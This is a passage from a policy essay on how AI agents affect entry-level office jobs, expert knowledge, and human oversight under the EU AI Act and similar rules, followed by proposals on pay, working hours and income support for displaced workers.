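| Practice that remains | Learned mostly by doing (γ = 0.3) | Learned mostly by studying (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 62% | 87% |
| One tenth | 20% | 63% |

Extra study can make up the loss in the second kind of job, where a beginner with a tenth of the practice would need to study about 1.8 times as much. In the first kind, they would need to study 215 times as much.

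The accounts clerk's job is probably closer to the first kind. No course teaches that a certain haulage firm always sends its invoices under its parent company's name. The clerk learns this by entering the record wrongly and having the firm point out the mistake.

This damage would take a long time to show. Suppose 4% of a profession's expertise disappears every year through retirement and forgetting, and beginners' practice in the first kind of job falls by half. The profession would lose 7% of its expertise after five years and 21% after 20 years. The formula is an assumption about how people learn, but if it is roughly right, the early signs would appear in the hiring of beginners, not in the quality of supervision.

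### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace.

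Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Those in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before, and their departures fell at least as much as those in other jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. These findings match what the Missing Junior Loop would look like in its first years.

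But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and it is smaller in some of their own checks. The difference between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9 when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, or it may remove the effect of an unrelated problem in the graduate job market. Employment in exposed occupations was also moving differently from employment in other occupations before ChatGPT, because it boomed in the pandemic and then fell back. But it was roughly back at its pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of the boom can't explain the fall since then. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data, but in a large government survey it was only about 2 points and could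 have been chance.

Google economists attributed the original findings to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the 18 points, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

Beginners who aren't hired don't get the practice that would prepare them to supervise, whatever the reason companies stopped hiring. The reason matters later, because hiring would recover if interest rates caused the drop but probably wouldn't if agents did.

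### Why France and Canada look different

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France, found a similar pattern in French administrative records. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 20.8 points for this age group and 3.8 points for people over 50. Companies don't seem to have replaced permanent jobs with temporary ones, because hires on all contracts fell by 22.1% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed.

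In a follow-up, the same economists had AI agents rate how well generative AI could perform each of 16,740 skills without help, then lowered the rating for skills that need experience or human contact. French accounting clerks and technicians ranked at the top, with a score of 99 out of 100, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*. An accounting assistant's score is about four times a finance director's, though both spend as much time at a computer. Apprentices make up 5.4% of the most exposed group but 3.4% of employees overall, so the work that agents can do best is also work that France uses to train people.

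Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, for young workers or anyone else. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that, in the monthly survey, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% between 2022 and 2026 in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI is likelier to replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen further in the second group of jobs. The hiring rate for coding jobs did drop from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and the study's co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people in the pandemic.

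Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "young". The American gap is large at ages 22 to 25 and mostly gone by 26 to 30. The Canadian group covers ages 15 to 29, so it mixes graduates looking for a first office job with teenagers working in shops and people with several years' experience. Canada also faced American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration over the same period, which affected jobs of every kind.

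The studies also count different things. The 28.3% in France is a fall in the number of people hired in a year, and the 19% in the United States is a shortfall in the number employed. French departures fell too, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people, hires 250 a year and loses 250. After these falls, it would hire 179 and lose 193, so it would shrink by only 14 people in a year. The change in total employment would be hard to notice, even though people leaving university would find over a quarter fewer openings.

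Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* points out that French employers tend to adjust by hiring less because the law makes it hard to dismiss permanent staff. It also notes that the study measured how intensively firms used AI only at the start of 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened, so it can't show that the firms that adopted AI were the ones that then stopped hiring.

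Entry-level hiring in office jobs exposed to AI seems to have declined in the United States and France, but the evidence from Canada is a good reason to doubt that this is happening everywhere. How much AI has contributed is unknown.

Students may already be reacting. Enrolment in undergraduate computing courses in the United States has recently fallen, while undergraduate numbers overall have risen slightly. Computing had been growing quickly for years, so some of the fall may be a correction. But the fall also fits a warning from Antonin Bergeaud, one of the French economists, in Clubic's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*. He said that when firms don't recruit for several years, they stop training people, young people switch to other subjects, and a shortage follows.

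### Whether people learn less when AI helps

Employment figures count the beginners who get jobs but don't measure what they learn. A beginner who is hired but lets an agent do the work may miss as much practice as one who isn't hired.

Shen and Tamkin tested something close to this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had used. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

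Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write everything scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts, scored 65% or more. But each subgroup had only a handful of people, and people chose their own way of working, so more curious programmers may have both asked more and learned more. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few months on the job.

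Experienced people may lose skills as well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the system, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

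This doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse, though journalists have often cited it as proof. The clinics performed about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors were much busier. Even with the AI system on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. Something besides lost skill had probably changed, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. The result is still a reason to run a proper trial. It is worrying because looking for a growth that may not be there is much like looking for a wrong account number in 200 records.

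### Recording the experts

The Codifier's Curse has its own term in the model. Machines gain knowledge from research, and also from watching people:

knowledge gained from experts = capture rate × hours experts spend directing and checking

The capture rate is the share of experts' decisions that software records in a usable form. When a clerk fixes an agent's mistake, the fix becomes a training example for the next version only if the program logs it. Catalini and colleagues think unusual cases lose their value fastest this way, because once an expert solves and records one, it is no longer unusual for the machine.

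They compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten accountants have similar knowledge, and a company offers each of them $50,000 to record their work. Each recording improves the agent a little, which reduces every accountant's later earnings by $20,000. Any one accountant gains $30,000 by accepting, whatever the others do. But if all ten accept, each receives $50,000 and loses $200,000 in later earnings.

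AI developers already pay for such recordings. For *OpenCUA* (2025), XLANG Lab (the group behind OSWorld) and its partners recorded people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes during more than 22,000 tasks on ordinary computers, then trained computer-use agents on the recordings. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models that would teach its AI the work of junior bankers.

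Neither case quite matches the curse that Catalini and colleagues describe. The people in the OpenCUA recordings were doing everyday tasks, not correcting an agent, and the bankers were teaching beginners' work rather than their own. The bankers' case combines the two mechanisms, because senior people sold what they remembered of the job that had trained them, and the loss falls on the next group of juniors rather than on the sellers.

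Companies can also record expertise without meaning to. Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that remote work pushed firms to write down their practices in digital documents and procedures, which made their work easier to automate, and that firms that used more remote work later adopted generative AI faster.

So far the payroll data do not show that this has hurt experts. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed American jobs, employment grew by about 10% between late 2022 and mid-2026. Base pay differed little between exposed and other jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of these jobs. Either the curse acts slowly or experts keep learning things faster than companies can record them. An accountant's knowledge of suppliers goes out of date whenever one changes owners, and so does an agent trained on last year's corrections.

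### Other ways to learn

Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as the main remedy for the missing training. A trainee clerk could work through 200 old invoices, some with planted errors, and find out within seconds which errors they missed. In real work, they might see one forged invoice in several years. Suppose real practice has fallen to a tenth of its old level and the trainee spends the freed time on simulations that teach half as much per hour. By the formula, new expertise in a job learned mostly by doing would then be 66% of its old level, compared with 20% without the simulations.

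That still leaves a third missing, and someone has to pay for the hours. Beginners used to be paid while they learned, because typing records was useful to the company. A simulation produces nothing to sell, and a company that pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor. Simulations also contain only the errors that somebody thought of. They work much better for tasks with a known right answer, such as matching an invoice, than for tasks like choosing a research project, where nobody will know the right answer for years.

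Another reply is that beginners should direct agents from their first day and learn the job by supervising. They would see far more finished work than juniors who do it all themselves. But the experiments so far suggest that exposure alone isn't enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programming skill helped people fix silent defects, but frequent use of agents did not. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin found that the programmers who learned least were those who let the assistant do everything.

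Supervision may nevertheless be partly a separate skill that people can learn faster than the task itself. With practice at checking, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got much better at fixing silent defects within a single session, and the online workers in the Google DeepMind study judged facts more accurately. But the programmers found out afterwards where they had gone wrong, and real supervisors often don't. A clerk, for example, won't hear about an error if no supplier complains.

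A supervisor may not need much experience of the task. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels. If that holds for accounting, a company could keep a modest share of the data entry for its new clerks, have them compare their records with the agent's, and show them every mistake that they or the agent made. The clerks would work more slowly than the agent for a year or so, but the company would lose much less than if it gave up the agents, and it would have someone who can tell when the agent is wrong.

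## Laws and agreements that require a human supervisor

Some laws and union agreements forbid companies from using AI agents without human supervision, even when the agent is accurate and the company has few trained checkers. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 sets rules for what the act calls human oversight.

### What the AI Act asks of supervisors

Article 14 covers only AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, developers must design these systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. The supervisors must be able to:

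- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

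These duties do not require a person to approve every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on enforcing them, points out that a person must be able to override the system but need not be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to require a person in each one.

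Suppose a bank's agent decides on 1,000 personal loans a week. One supervisor could satisfy Article 14 by monitoring the agent and stopping it if refusals suddenly doubled, without opening most of the files. To keep the refusals outside Article 22, a person would have to consider each one. The data protection law allows some fully automated decisions, such as those needed for a contract, but the applicant can then ask for a person to review the case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that a supervisor who really monitors the agent may protect applicants better than one who signs every refusal without thinking.

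### Which agents it covers, and when

The clerk's agent is probably not high-risk. The act lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, and updating supplier records isn't among them. But if the personnel department uses the same agent to sift job applications, the high-risk rules apply. The company may also take on the developer's duties, according to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a lawyers' guide from Data Protection Report. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk from the start unless its documentation consistently rules out such uses.

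That reading comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. Under the draft, a developer can't avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a person who approves the output. Splitting the work among several agents that would each look harmless doesn't avoid it either, because the Commission would judge them as one system.

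No company has to follow Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore go without Article 14's safeguards for years. The exemption may be short for agents, since developers replace the underlying models every few months, but that depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

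The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. The amendments also softened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Employers must now support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

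### Why critics call such rules a false comfort

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to supervise government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by the algorithm alone, while others require that officials be able to overrule it or that they provide "meaningful" input. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the supervision these policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because agencies and vendors can shift the blame to the official who was supposed to catch the errors.

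Green's evidence came mostly from older software that scores people or recommends decisions, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Newer experiments with agents support his first conclusion, at least for people who answer approval prompts. The second is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms the agencies would have rejected if the rules had not required a human check.

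Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm and show evidence that the planned supervision works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. For example, a benefits office might test its caseworkers on old files with known errors, publish how many they caught, and let the city council vote. This would be slow, and it fits public agencies better than private companies, which don't answer to voters.

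Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, companies' exaggerated environmental claims. The phrase comes from robotics, where a machine sends readings to an operator, who sends commands back. They argue that AI decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase reassures people without telling them what the person does. Some data protection rights apply only to decisions made solely by machines, which gives companies a reason to add a person with little influence. The EU's top court narrowed that loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

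Their complaint about the metaphor fits computer-use agents less well, since an agent works in a loop of screenshots and clicks that a person can interrupt. But they also suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports it, and few companies that advertise human supervision could answer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds the phrase "human in the loop" throughout current American plans for AI in government, from the White House to the states.

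### Writing the rules for effect

A defender of these rules can reply that a badly specified duty should be specified better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what supervisors need before they can intervene, including permission to act, knowledge of the subject, a correct picture of the situation, and willingness to take responsibility. Interventions also have to be quick and easy enough for someone to make. The table compares the AI Act with a stricter rule that a regulator could write.

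| What the supervisor needs | What the AI Act requires | What a stricter rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to override and stop the system | No penalty for stopping it in good faith |
| Time | "Necessary support" | A minimum time per case, or a maximum number of cases a day |
| Information | Output the supervisor can interpret | Access to the original documents as well as the AI's summary |
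| Competence | Competence and training | A pass on test cases before starting the job |
| Performance | No minimum | A published share of planted errors caught and of correct results spoiled |

The last row would do the most to answer Green because it would show whether the supervision works. Article 14 lists abilities that supervisors must have, but a company could claim to comply by providing a training course and a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check such claims.

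Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors requires planting many of them. A reviewer who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 planted ones, so a company would have to plant roughly 100 to measure the rate to within about ten points. That is feasible for a team that reviews thousands of applications, but not for a clerk who updates supplier records once a month.

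### Doctors, train crews, pilots and truck drivers

Several industries already have rules that require human supervision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI, but only a doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse, delay or reduce treatment as medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal on those grounds. Software can still approve treatment on its own, so people review the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient most.

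A doctor's signature achieves little if the doctor has no time to read the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system handled routine, inexpensive claims. At that speed, all the refusals took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Neither California's law nor Arizona's sets a minimum review time, so insurers could still comply on paper with a small fraction of those hours.

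Union contracts at most large American railways have long required a conductor as well as a driver on freight trains. The federal railway regulator proposed requiring two-person crews in 2016, while admitting that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe. It dropped the proposal in 2019 and adopted a similar rule, with exceptions, in 2024. The arrangement has saved jobs, though the railways pay a second wage on every train. The second person can walk the length of a stopped train or uncouple burning wagons, but the effect on accidents is unclear. Three people were aboard the train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. Canadian investigators couldn't determine whether a one-person crew contributed to the 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster, which killed 47 people.

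Aviation's crew rules have been better tested. Larger airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and the American pilots' union wanted a third person in newer, more automated jets too. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly them safely, and the third position gradually disappeared. Manufacturers later proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. A 2025 study for the European Union's aviation safety agency found that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two, partly because a lone pilot may fall ill and has no one to cross-check them.

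In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that airlines could save about $35 billion a year by flying without pilots. A good part of that would come from removing the second pilot. But the two pilots usually take turns flying, so they keep the skills that Bainbridge's plant operators lost. A co-pilot is therefore a better model for an agent's supervisor than someone who only watches.

California's legislature twice voted to require a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024, saying regulators already had enough authority. Such a rule would remove most of the reason to automate, since drivers' pay and benefits make up over 40% of the cost of running a truck, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, began running them in Texas in spring 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat.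 Within weeks it put an observer back because Paccar, which makes the trucks and had its own reputation at risk, asked for one.

### Withdrawing the person in stages

A regulator can require close supervision at first and loosen it in stages. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

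The early stages would reveal common errors but could miss rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could still be about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error, but some errors, such as a bad reaction, appear only after the patient has used the cream. The remaining risk is acceptable for acne because the stakes are low and the list is short, but 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill one patient in 1,000.

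Sampling can find errors that the early stages missed, but it is slow. If the physician checks 50 random prescriptions a week, an error that affects 1% of patients has about a 40% chance of turning up in any one week and a 92% chance within five weeks. An error that affects one in 1,000 would take about 14 weeks to have a 50% chance of turning up.

A patient count is a poor basis for moving the pilot to its next stage unless the regulator also sets an error rate that would send it back a stage. With that addition, the design would suit many office jobs. For example, a clerk could approve the first 20 supplier records one by one, review the next 80 in a batch, and then check a sample. The clerk would go back to approving each record whenever the company installed a new model.

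### Letting the person who pays for losses decide

Lawmakers can also let whoever pays for an agent's mistakes decide how much to check its work. Companies that use AI are generally responsible for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

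The table uses invented figures to show how liability changes what a company buys. The company considers the checks in order, for one run through the 200 supplier records.

| Check | Cost | Harm it prevents | Worth buying if the company bears 10% of the harm? | Worth buying if it bears all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI checker compares records with invoices | $5 | $150 | Yes, it saves $15 | Yes |
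| The clerk phones 20 suppliers whose accounts changed | $50 | $300 | No, it saves $30 | Yes |
| The clerk compares all 200 records again | $200 | $100 | No | No |

Under full liability the suppliers get their phone calls, which might not happen under a law requiring a person to look at every record. But full liability leads to human checking only where that is the best way to prevent losses, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps a job.

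Insurers can also require human supervision. Some payment-fraud policies already cover a payment to a changed bank account only if the company confirmed the change by phone. An insurer could require the same confirmation for payments handled by an agent, and charge a lower premium if the agent can prepare payments but not send them. Insurance can also replace a human professional's liability. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in another Utah pilot, had obtained a malpractice policy covering the AI system.

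Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, though, and last year's losses may be a poor guide to those this year's agents will cause. In 2025, some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their ordinary business policies. If such exclusions become common, companies will bear the losses themselves, and a small company that can't pay them has less reason to be careful.

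Victims also have to prove what happened, and in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made this easier in cases involving AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that if anything settles whether a company's human fallback is real before late 2027, it will be contracts. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that goes on sale from 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property or lost data. A supplier that loses a month's income because its payment went to an old account would have to rely on its contract with the buyer.

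### Accuracy and accountability

The strongest objection to compulsory supervisors is that they can make results worse. Where the AI is more accurate, a reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct, and people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. Even trained specialists can rely too much on AI. In one study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI help, and over-reliance on the AI accounted for 45.5% of their errors. A law requiring supervision could therefore make patients worse off, at considerable expense, and stay in force long after the AI had improved.

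The best reply is that the people affected need more than accuracy. Someone refused a loan or a benefit needs a person who can hear their side, reverse the decision and take responsibility for it. Designers of agents seem to neglect this. Shi and DiFranzo audited public documents and found only one that clearly described how people could challenge an agent's actions. They warn that an agent can follow company policy perfectly and still leave a customer without recourse.

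Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen without a human supervisor who has the power to stop an automated system. The government largely replaced human checks with an automatic calculation of whether welfare recipients had been overpaid, and unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on these debts, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the claims were wrong, but she had no power to stop them. Because some officials had already seen the problem, a supervisor who could refuse the claims would have helped more than one who was better at spotting errors.

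Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, although the company had switched off the car's emergency braking and had more influence than the driver over how the car worked. A rule that names a responsible supervisor should therefore leave the company liable for the conditions in which that supervisor works.

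Much of the conflict disappears if people decide appeals instead of checking every decision. Suppose the bank's agent refuses 300 of the 1,000 loans, 10 of them wrongly. If 8 of those 10 applicants appeal, along with 40 whom the agent rightly refused, a loan officer has 48 files to read. One in six contains a mistake, compared with one in 100 across all 1,000. Applicants can also supply facts the agent never had, such as a new job, so the officer has a real chance of improving the result.

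Many people never appeal. Thousands of Robodebt's victims paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't find their old payslips or assumed the government was right. A bank or agency that relies on appeals would still need someone to reopen a random sample of the refusals nobody contested.

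## Proposals for pay, ownership and income as supervision changes

A law can require a company to employ a supervisor without settling what the supervisor earns, or how other people live if one supervisor replaces ten clerks. Proposals for dealing with these questions depend mostly on how many workers companies still need. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, sorts its recommendations to the US government by the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends help for people who change jobs, such as training grants. At about 10%, it puts larger unemployment benefits first. If unemployment exceeds any level on record, it would consider a basic income and public shares in companies. Anthropic sells the agents that may cause the unemployment, and says it is willing to help pay for the response.

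### Pay and workload for people who direct agents

If directing agents is management work, as Kit Krugman of Altana suggests, employers need a way to grade it. Counting agents as if they were staff would reward people for starting more of them. Britain's National Health Service scores each job on 16 factors, including mental effort, freedom to act, and responsibility for money and staff. A company with a similar scheme could give the accounts clerk points for the payments that depend on the clerk's checks, regardless of how many agents do the work.

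A 10% raise for a clerk on $30 an hour costs about $6,200 a year. It pays for itself if the clerk prevents seven wrong payments that would each have done $1,000 of harm. But a raise may not improve anyone's checking, and where an AI checker does the job equally well, the higher wage gives the employer another reason to switch to the AI. Supervisors have the strongest case for a raise where a law or a customer requires a person to do the checking.

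Workers could also bargain over how much agent work one person oversees. Nurses in California won similar limits on patients per nurse through their union's campaign for a state law. These took effect in 2004, and since 2005 a nurse on a general surgical ward may have at most five patients. Linda Aiken and colleagues estimated in 2010 that surgical deaths would have been 14% lower in New Jersey and 11% lower in Pennsylvania if nurses there had cared for as few patients as nurses in California did. The estimate comes from comparing hospitals, so other differences between them may explain part of it.

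A cap on finished tasks per person makes more sense than a cap on the number of agents. By the fan-out formula, a person can keep 2.4 fast agents or 3.6 slower ones busy, and finishes 17 tasks a day either way. A cap of three agents would therefore restrict only the person with slower agents. A cap of nine tasks a day would leave 27 minutes to check each one instead of five.

The supervisor's time would then cost about $27 per task instead of $14, and a competitor without the limit could undercut the company. Even with the longer check, the task would still cost less than the $48 it costs for a person to do it by hand. The check is worth the extra $13 if it prevents a $1,000 error at least once in 80 tasks. An industry-wide limit would prevent the undercutting, at least within one country.

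### A shorter working week

OpenAI proposes that workers take some of the gains from AI as time off. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces the company's April paper on economic policy as a starting point for discussion. According to NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*, the company wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, with output and service held constant. If a trial works, the employer would make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up the hours as paid leave.

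If employers cut working hours by a fifth without cutting pay, they pay 25% more per hour, so staff must produce 25% more per hour to keep the labour cost of each task the same. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 staff cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. Revenue held steady on average, burnout fell, and 56 of the organisations continued with shorter hours after the trial. But the organisations had volunteered, and the trial had no comparison group of similar employers that kept their usual hours.

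An employer can also use the gain to employ fewer people. If agents make a team of ten 25% more productive, ten people working 32 hours can do the old work, and so can eight working 40. At $30 an hour, dismissing two people saves about $125,000 a year. To bring about the shorter week instead, a government would have to make up much of that difference, or unions would have to win shorter hours in negotiations. Germany has long done something similar in recessions. Under its short-time work scheme, employers cut hours instead of jobs, and public insurance replaces at least 60% of workers' lost net pay.

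A four-day week may also not suit people who check agents' work. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so supervisors might do better with five shorter days. Agents can keep working on the fifth day, which would leave supervisors with a backlog of finished records to check on Monday.

### When the next job pays less

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference in pay when they lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Anthropic recommends it for its mildest scenario. The United States ran a version for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The program paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to those whose new job paid no more than $50,000.

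A clerk who goes from $30 an hour to $22 loses about $16,600 a year. The scheme would pay half of that, $8,300 a year, and reach its limit after 14 months. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied it in 2024 and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They concluded that it paid for itself, because people with jobs pay taxes and draw fewer benefits.

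That result comes from an economy with plenty of other jobs, and wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find one. Senator Mark Kelly's bill for an AI Horizon Fund would cover that person with unemployment benefits that replace at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The clerk would get at least $900 a week, or $23,400 in all. New taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits would pay for the fund, which would start with a $30 billion advance from the Treasury.

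If the fund paid the whole benefit, $30 billion would cover about 1.3 million such clerks, fewer than the roughly 1.7 million additional Americans who would be out of work if unemployment rose by one percentage point. States already pay part of the benefit, so the fund could cover more people, but Kelly also wants it to pay for small-business support and for training in jobs that rely on human trust and physical presence. In Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of outside ideas that the company does not necessarily endorse, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest starting a programme for displaced workers at about $700 million a year. That would pay Kelly's benefit to 30,000 clerks.

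Twenty-six weeks is also a short time if the occupation itself is disappearing.

### Training, and tools for checking

In the same collection, Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative research group, propose paying employers $10,000 a year for each trainee in a structured programme, with money taken from existing university subsidies. An accounts department could use the money to keep some of the typing for new clerks. A more modest bill from House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would refund 30% of a company's spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

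Job training is worth paying for because supervisors who know a job moderately well do much better than novices, and companies that expect trainees to leave will train too few people. It won't solve mass unemployment, though. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who has his own bill, says that relying on training for that "would be like offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.

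Checking tools deserve public money for a similar reason, since a company that buys one often protects its suppliers and customers more than itself. Britain's payments regulator ordered large banks to compare the name on a payment with the name on the account before the money leaves, and they have done so since 2020. The EU has required the same of eurozone banks since October 2025. A check like this would stop most of the clerk's misdirected payments, whoever typed the account number. It would miss a fraudster who opened an account in a name close enough to the supplier's.

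Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on economic policy, mainly for trials of public policies, and OpenAI offers grants of up to $100,000 for such research. Neither programme is specifically for building tools like the banks' name check.

### Payment for the work agents learned from

Agents learn partly from recordings of people at work, and some economists have argued that people should be paid for these recordings as they are for other labour. Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and colleagues made this case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). A single person has little bargaining power, because a developer can buy similar recordings from someone else. In Catalini and colleagues' dilemma, each of the ten accountants gains by selling but loses heavily when all of them sell. A union or professional body that sold the recordings jointly could hold out for a price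 that covered the loss.

American musicians bargained for a share of the income from records in the 1940s, when recorded music was replacing live bands in bars and on the radio. Their union's members stopped making records in August 1942. One large record company settled after about a year, and the last two held out until late 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a small royalty on every record, which it used to hire out-of-work musicians for free public concerts.

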